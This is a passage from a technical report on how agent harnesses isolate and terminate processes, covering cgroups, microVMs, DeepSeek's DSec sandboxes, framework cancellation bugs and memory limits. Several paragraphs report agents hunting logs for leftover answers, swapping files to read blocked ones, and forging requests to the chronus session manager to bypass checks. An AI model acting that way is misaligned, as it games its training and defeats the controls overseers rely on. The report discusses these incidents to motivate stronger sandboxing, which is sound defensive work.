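| Session | The same, plus leftovers from earlier tasks | All running work in the session |
| Agent | Everything the agent has ever left running | Everything, including the agent if its loop runs in the tree |

These lifetimes can be nested. *Tracekit Box* (2026) describes a system that gives every agent job its own microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel. Inside the microVM, a harness could start a separate process tree for each command.

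### What a short life buys and what it breaks

Suppose an agent's first command puts an API key in a shell variable and starts a debugging server on port 8080. If all commands share one shell, a later command, perhaps an install script from an unknown package, can read the key and can't use the port because the server still holds it. If each command has its own process tree, the variable disappears when the first shell exits, and the supervisor kills the server along with the rest of that tree.

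Killing a short-lived process also loses less work. If the test suite runs out of memory in its own cgroup, the agent loses one test run. If the suite shares a cgroup with the rest of the task and `memory.oom.group` is set, the kernel also kills the database, the development server and the shell.

Rebuilding that lost state can take much longer than restoring the files. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured this for coding agents that try several solutions and undo the bad ones. The baseline method took 14.2 seconds to restore an earlier state. Copying the old files back took 4% of that time, restarting the agent and reloading its indexes took 45%, and replaying its earlier commands took 51%.

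Short process lifetimes mainly cause problems for long-running services. A test suite may need a database that stays up across several tool calls, but running each command in its own PID namespace would kill the database after the first call. A harness can avoid this by offering a separate tool that starts each service in a cgroup with its own limits and lets it run until the task ends.

Installed packages are files, so they survive the process that installed them unless the harness also discards the file system. A copy-on-write workspace stores changes separately from the original files, so the harness can decide later whether to keep them. Warm caches are harder to keep. An index that a Python interpreter spent several seconds loading into memory is lost when the interpreter exits, so every new process tree has to load it again.

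DeltaBox, which Dong and colleagues built, tries to keep warm state without keeping one process alive throughout. After an action, the agent forks a frozen copy of itself. To return to that point, DeltaBox switches the file system back to the matching version and forks the frozen copy without copying its memory. Restoring a state took 1.86 milliseconds on average, compared with 425 and 644 milliseconds for E2B and CubeSandbox, two sandboxes that restore whole virtual machines. Saving the state took another 10.83 milliseconds, but DeltaBox did this while the agent waited for the model.

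The fast method works for single-threaded agents. DeltaBox restores agents with several threads or processes from a saved image instead, so a test suite with eight workers would not achieve the 1.86-millisecond time.

### Five units that a harness can throw away

The lightest disposable unit is an ordinary process with restrictions on what it can access. A container adds its own file system and namespaces but still uses the host's kernel. Google's gVisor adds a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program between the container and the host. A microVM and a full virtual machine both run a complete guest kernel on virtual hardware, but the microVM has far fewer virtual devices.

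Wang and Zheng measured the start-up time of their process sandbox, Sandlock, by running `/bin/echo`, a program that prints its arguments and exits. The command took about 6 milliseconds in Sandlock (the median of 20 runs after a warm-up), about 5 milliseconds longer than it took unconfined. Docker, in its ordinary form with root privileges, took about 260 milliseconds, roughly 44 times as long as Sandlock. The tests ran on a workstation with an AMD Ryzen 5 5500U processor, 8 GB of memory and Linux 6.18.

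The Docker figure comes from a comparison by Sandlock's own developers, but it is in line with other measurements. *Unikernels vs. Containers* (2025) reports that a Go program in Docker took 158 milliseconds to answer its first request, and a Node.js program took 220. *Goldilocks Isolation* (Moore and Zenla, 2025) reports 381 milliseconds for Docker and 740 milliseconds more than that for Moore and Zenla's own product, which runs each container in a virtual machine. The choice of `/bin/echo` favours Sandlock because the program does almost nothing, whereas a quarter of a second makes no practical difference to a ten-minute test suite.

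Start-up times for microVMs vary more, partly because researchers stop timing at different points. In *Firecracker*, which describes the microVM software Amazon built for its Lambda service, Agache, Brooker and colleagues (2020) stopped timing when the guest kernel started its first process. They used a stripped-down kernel and no network. In *Nanvix*, Segarra, Penna and colleagues (2026) waited until a small web server inside the sandbox answered a request, so their figure includes the virtual network and the application.

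| Unit | Start-up | Memory it adds | Kernel that kills one command inside | What a fault in that kernel takes down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandboxed process | 6 ms | A supervisor | Host | The whole machine |
| Container | 158–381 ms | Container engine | Host | The whole machine |
| Container behind gVisor | 161 ms to first reply | A user-space kernel and a file helper | gVisor's | One container |
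| MicroVM (Firecracker) | 125–150 ms to first process; 1,055 ms to first reply, or 69 ms from a snapshot | About 3 MB, plus the guest's kernel and caches | Guest | One microVM |
| Full virtual machine (QEMU) | Typically seconds | About 131 MB, plus the guest's kernel and caches | Guest | One virtual machine |

Segarra and colleagues measured the gVisor and first-reply figures on one server, but they were also comparing a rival system of their own. The memory figures for the two kinds of virtual machine come from Agache and colleagues. In every row, a fault in the host's kernel can still take down everything on the machine.

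The choice of guest kernel may explain much of the gap between 125 and 1,055 milliseconds. Agache and colleagues found that the standard Ubuntu kernel added 900 milliseconds to the boot time, partly because it kept probing for old hardware that Firecracker doesn't emulate.

A snapshot avoids the boot by loading the saved memory of a machine that has already started. Every copy contains whatever the snapshot contained, so Segarra and colleagues warn that a snapshot shared between customers must hold no customer's code. They also warn that each copy needs fresh randomness after it starts, because otherwise two copies could generate the same secret keys.

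gVisor has a modest start-up time but slows some programs while they run. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes agents for healthcare, reports 2 to 5 extra milliseconds for each new network connection and 20–40% of overhead on sequential file reads. It treats both as minor because the agents wait 500 to 3,000 milliseconds for each model reply. A large build that reads thousands of files would probably suffer more. gVisor's separate kernels also don't guarantee separate files. According to *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026), containers started from the same image may share its files on the host, and one container can learn about another's activity by timing its own access to them.

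### When a fresh start is worth it

If a task makes 300 tool calls and each runs in a new sandbox, start-up adds about 1.5 seconds with Sandlock, 21 seconds with Firecracker snapshots, 78 seconds with Docker and more than five minutes with freshly booted microVMs. These totals are rough because they combine figures from different machines. Over the same 300 calls, the agent would wait two and a half to fifteen minutes for the model, at half a second to three seconds per reply. A new container for every call is therefore tolerable in many cases, but a freshly booted microVM makes more sense for a whole task, because it then boots only once.

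The harness can hide much of the delay by preparing the next unit while the model is computing. Amazon does something similar by keeping a small pool of microVMs that have booted but not yet run any customer's code. Agache and colleagues calculate the size of this pool as follows:

```
pool size = creations per second × seconds per creation
```

If a microVM takes 125 milliseconds to boot, a service needs one spare for every eight it creates per second, so creating 5,000 per second would require 625 spares.

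Preparing units early spares the user the wait, but the machine still has to do the work. *Profiling the Energy Consumption of Serverless Functions with Joule Profiler* (Woirhaye, Faticanti et al., 2026) measured the energy used to start and destroy several kinds of sandbox. For containers, destruction accounted for 40–47% of that energy, yet most studies of start-up ignore it because the user never waits for it. Starting and destroying a Docker container took less than a tenth of the total energy only when the Rust program inside it computed for more than about 3.3 seconds. A new container would therefore add almost nothing to the energy used by a ten-minute test suite, but it would use far more energy than listing a directory.

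They also found that Firecracker used less energy than QEMU to start a virtual machine but 4 to 29 times as much to destroy one. Firecracker still used 5–18% less energy overall. These tests used unikernels, which combine a program with only the kernel parts it needs, so the ratios may differ for a full Linux guest. The server ran one sandbox at a time, and the researchers treat their energy figures as upper bounds for a busy machine.

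### Killing a microVM from the host

Each Firecracker microVM is one process on the host. Its virtual processors are threads of that process, and the guest's memory is part of the process's memory. To shut the microVM down, according to Agache and colleagues, it is enough to kill that process. The steps are ordinary ones for the host's kernel:

1. The supervisor sends SIGKILL to the Firecracker process, or writes a 1 to the `cgroup.kill` file of its cgroup.
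2. The host's kernel ends the threads, so the virtual processors stop and no code in the guest runs again.
3. The host's kernel frees the memory that held the guest kernel and every guest process, and closes the virtual disk and network devices.

This method doesn't need the guest kernel to find processes or deliver signals. It removes a fork bomb, a daemonised database or a process stuck inside the guest kernel in the same way, and it works even if the guest kernel has crashed. The host kernel still has to end one process of its own.

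The host can't kill a single command inside the guest, because the whole guest appears there as one process with a few threads, however many processes it is running. Setting `pids.max` to 256 on the host would therefore not stop a fork bomb in the guest at 256 processes. To end one tool call and keep the rest of the task running, the supervisor needs a helper inside the guest that uses the guest's own cgroups. A sensible design has the guest's kernel end single commands and the host's kernel end the whole virtual machine if that fails.

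Killing the guest from the host also loses any recent file changes still in the guest's memory, unless the supervisor first allows a grace period for saving them.

### DeepSeek's sandboxes

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek runs one of the largest agent sandbox systems with published figures. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company uses the system to train and test agents. During training, a model attempts many tasks in sandboxes, and the training software adjusts the model based on the results.

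One unit of DSec has nearly 160 machines, with a total of 30,000 processor cores and about 250 TB of memory. It serves about 3 million sandboxes a day, an average of 35 per second, with up to 380,000 running at once. At peak, DSec has to create more than 5,000 per second, because a single job can request 32,000 sandboxes together.

When a request arrives, DSec checks the caller's permissions and then samples a few suitable machines at random and picks the least loaded. A program on that machine, called the edge, creates the sandbox or refuses if the machine is too full. The caller chooses one of four backends:

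- **FnCall** runs short tasks that need no memory of earlier ones, such as compiling a file or checking the answer to a programming exercise.
- **Containers** handle most software engineering and general tool use.
- **MicroVMs**, which run on Firecracker, are for security tasks and other work that needs stronger isolation.
- **Full virtual machines** run Android and other complete operating systems, as well as graphical programs.

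DSec runs FnCall and ordinary containers inside QEMU virtual machines. Some of DeepSeek's agents have crashed the kernel their container runs on. Such a crash should take down all the containers in that virtual machine but leave the physical machine running.

Stronger isolation reduces how many sandboxes fit on a machine. DeepSeek has stably run 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs on one machine, though it does not present either number as a limit. One machine can hold this many because sandboxes spend most of their time waiting for the model. About 90% of them use no more than 5% of the processor capacity they request.

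Memory is the harder constraint, because an idle sandbox still occupies it. The 3 MB that Agache and colleagues measured covers only the Firecracker program. A guest also keeps its own copies of files that the host may already have cached, and it doesn't automatically return memory its programs have freed to the host. In a test by Huang and colleagues, letting microVMs share the host's cached files cut peak memory use by 40%.

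DSec's sandboxes are long-lived compared with a tool call. The median lifetime is 17.4 minutes for containers and 15.5 minutes for microVMs, and at least 1% of each last more than three hours. Within a sandbox, every shell session has its own process tree, which DSec ends when the session closes. Files and installed packages last as long as the sandbox.

DSec reclaims a sandbox when its time-to-live runs out, unless the caller stops it first. The example code sets an idle timeout of 300, presumably in seconds. With millions of sandboxes a day, some callers will crash or fail to clean up, and without a timeout their sandboxes would hold memory indefinitely.

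### Why FnCall reuses its containers

Creating a container can take longer than running an FnCall task, so DSec creates containers in advance, runs each task in one of them, and then frees that container for another task. For some GPU work, it also keeps Python processes running with the necessary libraries loaded.

Between tasks, DSec performs what Huang and colleagues call "best-effort cleanup", which means it tries to remove the previous task's state but does not guarantee success. A background process, temporary file or changed setting could survive into the next task. A leftover process could read the next task's code or use up its memory, and a leftover file could contain the answer to an exercise. Huang and colleagues give FnCall the lowest isolation rating of the four backends.

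This risk matters in training because models look for shortcuts. In DSec's other sandboxes, agents have searched log files and internal communication channels for leftover answers. Huang and colleagues don't report such a leak between FnCall tasks. But a model that found one could score well without solving the exercise, and training would reward the shortcut.

Amazon's Lambda also reuses its sandboxes, but under a stricter rule. According to Agache and colleagues, a microVM runs many calls in sequence, all to the same function, and Amazon replaces it after at most 12 hours. In their example, a function that adds one to a counter returns rising numbers on successive calls because the counter stays in memory. State still leaks between calls, but only within one customer's function.

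FnCall could reduce the risk without creating a new container for every task. It could run each task in a new cgroup and PID namespace inside the reused container, which would let it reliably kill all of the task's processes before the next task began. It would still have to replace the writable files. The pre-loaded Python processes are harder to protect, because a task running inside one can change the libraries that the next task uses. It would be safer to fork a child from the pre-loaded process for each task and discard the child afterwards.

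### Pausing sandboxes when training stops

DeepSeek's scheduler regularly interrupts training jobs to give their graphics processors to other work. In earlier versions of the system, the agent's loop ran inside the training job, so each interruption killed the loop but left its sandbox running. To recover, the training software reused the results recorded in a log of the agent's commands, because running the commands again could have repeated their side effects.

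Starting with the model DeepSeek-V4.1, the loop runs on DSec, outside the jobs that the scheduler interrupts. An interrupted training job resumes by reconnecting to the waiting agents, without replaying a log.

The waiting sandboxes would still occupy memory, so the training software has DSec pause them. For a container, DSec freezes all the processes, raises `memory.swap.max` so their memory can move to disk, and has the kernel reclaim it. For a microVM, DSec saves the machine's memory and processor state to a snapshot and then kills the Firecracker process. The next request to a paused sandbox resumes it.

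Killing the Firecracker process therefore ends a microVM permanently only if no restorable snapshot remains. A snapshot taken while the test suite's processes were multiplying would contain all of them, and they would keep multiplying after the restore. To stop such a sandbox permanently, a supervisor also has to block further requests to it and delete the snapshot.

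## How does automatic termination fail?

The kernel can kill a whole cgroup after a single write, but only if the harness makes the write, the processes can act on the signal, the cgroup contains the right processes, and the kernel is still working. Each of these conditions has failed in practice. Most published evidence on AI agents concerns harnesses that report a command as stopped without ending its processes.

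### Cancelled runs that carry on

Developers often build harnesses from agent frameworks, libraries that supply the agent's loop and usually a way to cancel a run. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan tested whether cancellations and time limits stop the work in six frameworks, using the versions current in July 2026. Each test ran a minimal workflow without a language model. The tool was an ordinary function that logged when it acted. A framework failed if the function acted after the framework had reported a cancellation or timeout to the caller.

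| Framework | Cancelling a tool on a worker thread | Cancelling a purely asynchronous tool | Passing a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Action still happens | Stops | Action still happens |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Action still happens | No result | Stops |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Action still happens | Stops | Action still happens |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Action still happens | Stops | Asynchronous tools stop; the SDK refuses to put a timeout on others |
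| CrewAI | Action still happens | No result | Caller waits past the deadline, and the action happens |
| LangGraph.js | Does not apply | Action still happens | Action still happens |

LangGraph's Python version and Microsoft's framework have no built-in time limit for a run, so Khan set the deadline in the surrounding program. The results were the same in at least three environments.

The worker-thread failures have a simple cause. A Python harness typically runs many tasks in one thread and switches between them whenever one has to wait. A tool that blocks, such as a function that waits for a slow database, would hold up all the others, so the framework hands it to a separate worker thread. A cancellation then goes like this:

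1. The task that requested the tool is waiting for the worker thread's result.
2. The caller cancels the run, and Python raises a `CancelledError` in the waiting task, which ends.
3. The framework reports the run as cancelled.
4. The worker thread, which nothing has interrupted, sends the email or deletes the record. Its result is discarded.

Python has no safe way to end a thread from outside, and the kernel can't end one without killing the whole harness. A purely asynchronous tool does stop, because it runs inside the cancelled task and the cancellation error is raised in its own code the next time it waits. JavaScript can't interrupt a promise, its equivalent of an asynchronous task, so LangGraph.js acknowledges the cancellation but the action still happens.

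Cancelling a Python task that is waiting for a child process, such as a shell command, ends the wait but leaves the child running unless the harness kills it. The safest arrangement is to run every blocking tool as a separate process in its own cgroup. The harness can then catch the `CancelledError`, write to `cgroup.kill`, and wait for `populated` to reach 0 before reporting that the run has stopped.

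Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, a system for running long workflows reliably. A blocking task also acted after it was cancelled, but an otherwise identical task that sent regular heartbeats stopped cleanly, because Temporal delivers cancellations only through heartbeats. Temporal documents this behaviour. CrewAI's timeout is more misleading because the caller gets a timeout error for an action that has already happened.

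Pausing a run for human approval has a similar gap. If a model requests two actions at once and only one needs approval, the five frameworks that offer such a pause hold that one and carry out the other. Khan measured this on LangGraph with four live models, in tasks chosen to provoke it. An action went ahead during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs, ranging from 133 of 300 with GPT-4o to none with a DeepSeek model. SoundGate, an external gate that Khan built, held back every such action. On the independent benchmark τ-bench, the two models tested never combined an action that needed approval with a harmless lookup, so the gap may rarely appear in ordinary use.

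Khan also searched the frameworks' public issue trackers and found 13 reports of failed stops. Two concerned cancellation, including a LlamaIndex handler that kept executing until it finished, even though its run had ended. Khan treats this count as a lower bound, and none of these results gives a failure rate for real deployments.

### Processes that coding agents leave behind

In September 2025 a user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, had the agent run `sleep 300` on a Linux machine, then pressed the stop button. According to the forum report *Terminal leaks runninng processes when canceled*, the `sleep` process kept running as an orphan under systemd. The user asked why the command wasn't in its own cgroup, and noted that two simultaneous builds in the same repository could interfere with each other. A version built a week later had the same fault.

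Another Cursor user found four test processes in WSL, the Linux environment inside Windows, that had each used about 100% of a processor core for 19 to 25 hours or more, even after the editor had closed (*Agent shell commands survive after Cursor closes*). Cursor's team replied that this was a known bug in which the sandbox wrapper can hang while starting and the agent then retries without cleaning up the old processes. The suggested workaround was an older terminal tool that has no sandbox, so users had to give up isolation to avoid the hang.

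MCP servers are another common source of orphans, because a harness starts them for a conversation rather than for a command. After about 11 days of normal use, a user of Google's code editor Antigravity counted 1,706 leftover processes for a single database server (*[Bug] All MCP server processes are orphaned after conversation ends*). Antigravity started a shell, which started npm, which started the server, and nothing signalled these processes when the conversation ended. The user's search pattern matches all three, so the number of servers may be closer to 570. The report's memory figures are also inconsistent. It gives 65 MB per process and 14 GB in total, but 1,706 processes of that size would need about 110 GB. Swap use did fall by about 28 GB when the user killed all the leftovers.

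*The Subagent Resource Leak Problem* (Vaughan, 2026) describes the same fault in Codex CLI, which shut down a subagent's shells but not its MCP servers. Users found hundreds of orphaned processes holding more than 10 GB of memory.

When one program runs inside another, it can be unclear which of them should clean up. Reloading a Cursor window left up to three Claude Code processes running, using about 3.3 GB of memory in total, and the new panel hung (*Reload Window does not terminate extension child processes (Claude Code hangs)*). The user reported it to both companies, since either Cursor or the Claude Code extension could have ended the extension's child processes. In *Claude Code 2.1.29 failing to terminate spawned instances in Cursor Terminal* (2026), another user describes subagent processes that piled up in Cursor's terminal until memory ran out, but ended normally in an ordinary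 terminal. Anthropic has fixed some faults of this kind, including one where Claude Code processes didn't exit cleanly when VS Code closed on Windows and left MCP servers behind (Classmethod, *Claude Code v2.1.153 Major Updates*, 2026).

A watchdog doesn't help if its trigger never fires. Antigravity gives a helper process a connection to its parent, apparently so that the helper can exit when the connection closes. *[Bug] [RAM+CPU single-core] Orphan after window close* describes a parent that kept running after its window closed, used 99% of a core and held the connection open. Both processes ignored SIGTERM and needed SIGKILL.

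The process that records a task's output can keep running after the task finishes. In Antigravity 2.3.1, a test run could print "49 passed in 10.45s" while the editor still showed the task as running, and the stop button did nothing (*Completed Agent terminal tasks remain Running and leave uncancellable high-CPU log processes*). Processes named `log` kept using the processor until the user force-quit them. The user saw this with three different models, which suggests the fault was in the editor.

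These reports show that the faults exist, but not how often they occur. People whose processes end properly don't write to a forum about it, and nobody knows how many sessions ran without trouble.

Many of the remedies use process groups. The code editor Zed leaked a Claude Code process when a user started a new session while the agent was still responding. Fenner fixed this on Unix in *agent_servers* by killing the process group, and left Windows for later. Many of these reports come from macOS, which has no cgroups, so a process group may be the best simple option there. A job object would be more reliable on Windows, as would a cgroup on Linux.

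### Why a process can survive SIGKILL

The kernel doesn't destroy a process at the moment someone sends it SIGKILL. It marks the signal as pending, and the process dies when it is next about to return from the kernel to its own code. What happens in the meantime depends on what the process is doing:

| What the process is doing | Letter in `ps` | Effect of SIGKILL |
|---|---|---|
| Running its own code, such as an endless loop | R | The kernel interrupts it, and it dies almost at once |
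| Waiting for input or a timer | S | The kernel wakes it, and it dies |
| In a killable wait inside the kernel | D | The kernel wakes it, and it dies |
| In an uninterruptible wait inside the kernel | D | None until the wait ends |
| Already dead, with its exit status uncollected | Z | None |

Uninterruptible waits protect operations that the kernel can't safely abandon. *Creating controllable D state (uninterruptible sleep) processes* (Down, 2024) gives the example of a disk or other device that reads and writes main memory directly. The memory has to stay reserved until the device finishes, or the device could overwrite memory that the kernel has since given to another program. Such a wait normally lasts milliseconds, but if the device or its driver never finishes, the process never dies.

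A test suite can enter this state during ordinary work, for example if it reads test data from network storage and the storage server goes offline. MITRE's *Process Termination*, an entry in a catalogue of security defences, lists an offline file system as a cause of long uninterruptible waits. It warns that a process stuck in one can even prevent the machine from shutting down, in which case only cutting the power helps.

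Linux 2.6.25, released in 2008, made many of these waits less of a problem. A process that is being killed often has no reason to finish waiting, so kernel developers added a "killable" sleep that only fatal signals can interrupt. The change addressed a 2002 issue with the driver for OpenAFS, a network file system (*TASK_KILLABLE*). Few parts of the kernel used the new state at first. A 2008 LWN article, quoted in yohei-a (2015), reported fewer than ten uses, including the client for NFS, the usual Unix network file system, but no device drivers. Down found 539 lines that mentioned killable operations in the Linux 6.7 source. Since `ps` shows the letter D for both killable and unkillable waits, a supervisor often can't tell whether a SIGKILL will work until it has sent one.

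A process that survives keeps its memory and open files and stays in its cgroup, so `populated` stays at 1. A supervisor that waits for 0 without a time limit will hang as well. The supervisor needs a second deadline, after which it records the kill as failed. If processes remain after the final SIGKILL, systemd, for example, logs this, marks the service as failed, and leaves the next step to the administrator.

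Down discusses two more active responses. Rebooting the machine usually clears the stuck process, but it also ends everything else and can hide a driver bug. Dropping the process from the service's records lets a replacement start, but the old process still holds its resources and may conflict with the new one. For an agent's tool call, a reasonable compromise is to leave the stuck cgroup in place, count its memory as lost, and start the next command in a new group with a new copy of the files. If the command runs in a microVM, the supervisor can instead kill the whole microVM from the host, unless the host's own storage has stalled.

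Some of the tree's work can continue after all its processes are dead. For example, kernel threads, which `cgroup.kill` doesn't reach, may still be writing the tree's data to disk. More generally, the kernel does some work on a group's behalf without counting it toward that group's resource use.

### Zombies

A zombie is a process that has terminated but whose parent hasn't collected its exit status. It runs no code and the kernel has freed its memory, so there is nothing left to kill. According to Heo, zombies don't appear in `cgroup.procs`, and the kernel treats a group that contains only zombies as empty, so a supervisor can remove its directory.

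But a zombie still occupies a PID and a place under `pids.max`. In June 2026, the coding agent Devin's account submitted a fix for a service whose main program ran as process 1 in its container (devin-ai-integration (2026), in *[ATL-746] fix(daemon): reap orphaned subprocesses reparented to PID 1*). That program had inherited about 120 zombies and never collected them. Some were helpers that `git` had started for shell commands, and they remained as zombies after timeouts ended those commands. In the three-level configuration described earlier, that many zombies would take up 120 of the agent's 1,024 places even after the supervisor had removed the groups for the individual calls, and if more accumulated, `fork` would eventually fail for a healthy command.

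Zombies can accumulate much faster. According to *Codex desktop app on macOS continuously creates zombie SkyComputerUseService processes*, OpenAI's Codex desktop app for macOS started a helper about every 1.6 seconds, even with no agent task running, and never collected its exit status. This left about 2,250 zombies an hour.

The fix in Devin's case scans the process list every 60 seconds and collects any zombies whose parent is the main program. The tiny process 1 that sandboxes often use would prevent the build-up. If the parent that fails to collect its zombies is not process 1, ending it also works, because the zombies then pass to a new parent that can collect them.

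### When the kill takes the wrong process

The kernel's OOM killer generally picks the process that uses the most memory, after adjusting for `oom_score_adj`, but that process isn't always the one at fault. Suppose a test suite has started a database that uses a steady 900 MB, one worker has leaked memory until it uses 600 MB, and seven other workers use 70 MB each. The next allocations push the group to its 2 GB limit, and the kernel kills the database. The leaking worker can now grow by another 900 MB. The tests start to fail with connection errors, and a model that sees only those errors may try to repair code that isn't broken. Setting `memory.oom.group` prevents this by making the kernel kill the whole suite together.

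If the whole machine runs out of memory, the kernel may kill the harness itself. The kernel still compares individual processes rather than whole trees, so each of the suite's 256 processes is an unlikely target at 8 MB, even though together they use 2 GB. The three orphaned Claude Code processes in the Cursor report averaged about 1.1 GB. A harness of that size would probably die first, leaving the suite running without a supervisor unless a kill-on-close mechanism ends it. A memory limit on the suite's group helps because an OOM kill at that limit can only pick a process inside the group. This protection fails if the limits on all the groups add up to more than the machine's memory.

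Cleanup tools that people run on their own machines also risk killing the wrong process. The Cursor team advised running `pkill -f 'bun test'`, which ends every process whose command line contains that text, including a test the user started by hand. *cc-reaper*, theQuert's tool for removing orphans left by Claude Code, mainly kills process groups, but only those whose leader is a Claude session. Chrome and Cursor can have Claude processes in their own groups, so killing every group that contained one would close the user's browser or editor. The tool also spares a list of protected programs, such as MCP servers that several sessions share. Because a protected program can get stuck, the tool still kills one that has run for at least an hour and averages at least 80% of a core. It needs these rules because the process list no longer shows which session an orphan belonged to once its parent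 is gone. A cgroup for each session would have kept that information.

The code that tracks processes can also fail. In *Fixing Claude Code's process forking bug*, Kaul traced a runaway increase in processes to a faulty version of `pgrep`, a command that can list a process's children, which instead returned every process on the machine. Kaul suspects that Claude Code then ran `pgrep` again on each result, which would have multiplied the number of processes at every step. Replacing it with the macOS version seems to have fixed the problem. A harness that sent SIGKILL to every process on such a list would have tried to kill all of the user's programs.

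### When the kernel itself fails

Every mechanism described so far depends on a working kernel, and agents have crashed kernels by accident. Huang and colleagues describe a DeepSeek agent that ran a recursive text search from the top of the file system. The search reached `/proc`, whose files the kernel generates when a program reads them. Reading one of those files triggered a bug that crashed the kernel.

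The command was ordinary, and no limit on memory, processes or time would have prevented the crash. A crash ends the runaway command, but it also ends every other process on that kernel, including the supervisor if it runs there. In a second case, an agent working on a security exercise was supposed to send its attack commands to a separate target machine, but it ran them in its own container and crashed the underlying kernel.

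A third agent was looking for answers to its task. DeepSeek had blocked access to certain files, and the agent tried to read one by swapping its contents with another file's. The attempt corrupted the file system's internal records and forced it to shut down. The kernel was still running, but programs could no longer use the files they needed.

Agents have also interfered with the software that runs and ends their commands. In DSec's sandboxes, a program called chronus manages each shell session. Agents sent it forged requests and tried to replace the shell program it relies on, aiming to bypass checks or insert commands into later sessions. DeepSeek now uses AppArmor, a Linux security feature that constrains even agents running as root, to restrict access to chronus's files and sockets. Huang and colleagues say that these controls don't provide a general defence against destructive behaviour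 such as triggering kernel bugs.

The practical remedy is to run each agent in its own microVM and have a supervisor on the host kill the microVM if the guest stops responding.

In another DSec failure, which involved no kernel fault, an agent ran `yes`, a program that prints the same line forever. Chronus records a command's output so that the user can fetch it later, and it saved tens of gigabytes. `yes` is a single process that uses very little memory, so limits of 2 GB of memory and 256 processes would not have stopped it. A disk limit on its cgroup might not have helped either, because `yes` only writes to a pipe and the recorder writes to the disk.

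A deadline limits this kind of damage, but a cap on recorded output does so more directly. Once the recorder has saved, say, 50 MB, it can stop reading. The pipe then fills, and the kernel blocks `yes` until the supervisor kills its process group. The recorder could instead keep reading and discard the excess, which lets a useful command that prints a lot finish.

### How often does a kernel-level kill fail?

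There seems to be no published failure rate for kernel-level kills of agent workloads. Khan tested how frameworks stop a run, not how the kernel handles SIGKILL. Huang and colleagues describe cases but don't count them, although DeepSeek is well placed to measure the rate. The race between `fork` and `cgroup.kill` was found by reading the code, so its rate hasn't been measured either.

A useful test would have to separate outcomes that all look like "the kill failed". For each kill, it could record:

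- the reason for the kill, the kernel version, and the number of processes and threads in the group;
- the times at which the supervisor decided to kill, wrote to `cgroup.kill`, saw `populated` reach 0 and removed the group;
- every process still present after 1, 10 and 60 seconds, with its state and the place in the kernel where it was waiting;
- any process that the command had started outside the group;
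- any process outside the group that died at the same time, including the supervisor.

Running each command in its own disposable microVM would make stray processes easier to find, because any process that wasn't running before the command started must have come from it.

The test would also need many kills, since failures are probably rare. If none of *n* independent kills fails, the true failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Showing that fewer than 1 in 100,000 kills fail would take about 300,000 kills without a failure. That would take a developer a long time on one machine, but DSec runs about 3 million sandboxes a day, so it reaches 300,000 in about two and a half hours. Even at a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, a service that size would have about 30 failures a day if every sandbox ended with a kill.

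Ordinary commands would rarely produce the hardest cases, so a test should also create them on purpose. Down gives two ways to put a process into state D. The simpler one uses `vfork`, a variant of `fork` that makes the parent wait until its child exits or starts another program. That wait is killable, so the parent dies on SIGKILL and the test is too easy. To create a process that survives SIGKILL, Down freezes a file system with `fsfreeze` and has a program try to create a directory on it. The program then stays in state D, whatever signals it receives, until someone unfreezes the file system. The supervisor should give up waiting after its second deadline, report the failure and still be able to run the next command.

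## What does killing an agent's processes cost, and where should limits be set?

Even when a kill works as designed, an agent whose processes were healthy loses its work in progress. It has to repeat that work, and the model provider charges for the repeated tokens. A limit high enough to avoid such kills reserves memory that other agents can't use. The right limit depends on how much memory agents use and how steadily they use it.

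### What coding agents use

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCgroup*, measured Claude Code's memory and processor use once per second on tasks from SWE-rebench, a benchmark built from real code repositories. They recorded 144 runs, 111 with the model GLM-4.7-Flash on a local GPU and 33 of the same tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 over the internet. Each run had its own container with no resource limits, on one machine with 24 cores and 128 GB of memory.

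Claude Code itself used about 185 MB of memory. Test runs, package installations and similar commands raised the total to between 500 MB and 2 GB, usually for a second or two. In the most extreme run, on a medical imaging library called pydicom, memory peaked at 4,060 MB, 15.4 times its average of 264 MB. Memory grew by up to 3 GB per second across the runs. Sampling once per second can miss the top of a one-second burst, so the true peaks may have been higher.

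The amount depended on the command. Git commands added 13.5 MB on average, while the heaviest 5% of test commands added more than 518 MB with Haiku and 234 MB with GLM.

Past runs were a poor guide to later ones. Peak memory ranged from 197 MB to 4 GB across tasks. When Zheng and colleagues ran one task three times, it took 402, 222 and 259 seconds and produced a different solution each time. The slowest run took 1.8 times as long as the fastest. Three runs of one task can't show how much runs vary in general, but they do show that a limit based on one run may not fit the next.

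Start-up took 31–48% of the total time, the model 40–45%, and the tools 13–24%. Most of the start-up time went to Podman, the container software, which had to remap file ownership in images of 2.9 to 17.3 GB. The figures leave out the time to download those images. An average run lasted 5.8 minutes with Haiku and 10.8 with GLM, so replacing a whole container would take roughly two minutes or more. That delay comes from this set-up as much as from agents. When Anthropic moved its harness out of the container and started containers only on demand, the median wait for the model's first output fell by about 60%.

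### Reserving the peak

An operator can keep agents from running out of memory by reserving each one's peak usage. If that peak is 4 GB, a 128 GB machine can hold 32 agents. If each agent averages 264 MB, as the pydicom run did, all 32 use about 8.4 GB, leaving more than 90% of the memory idle. The processor has room for more agents, since Zheng and colleagues estimate that even 64 would use less than 36% of its capacity.

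*TideSand* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of waste in a later experiment on a different machine. The researchers replayed recorded agent runs on a 64-core server and admitted a sandbox only if its full configured allowance fitted. In a six-hour run on scientific tasks, the server averaged 23% processor use and never used more than a fifth of its memory.

Whether killing an idle process saves money depends on the price of the model. Li and colleagues calculate that processors and memory made up 16.4% of the total cost of running a set of command-line tasks with GPT-6 Sol, but 74.2% with the much cheaper GPT-6 Luna. It makes sense to hold idle memory to avoid repeating tokens when the model is expensive, but with a cheap model the memory may cost more than the repeated tokens.

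### Lower limits and repeated runs

A limit near the average would let about 500 agents fit on the same machine, but it would kill the pydicom run as soon as its tests started, even though nothing was wrong with them. Whether a lower limit is worthwhile depends on how often it kills runs.

Suppose a supervisor restarts every run that it kills, and that each attempt has the same independent probability *p* of ending in a kill. Every run needs one attempt, a fraction *p* of runs need another, *p*² need one more, and so on:

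```
expected attempts = 1 + p + p² + ... = 1 / (1 - p)
```

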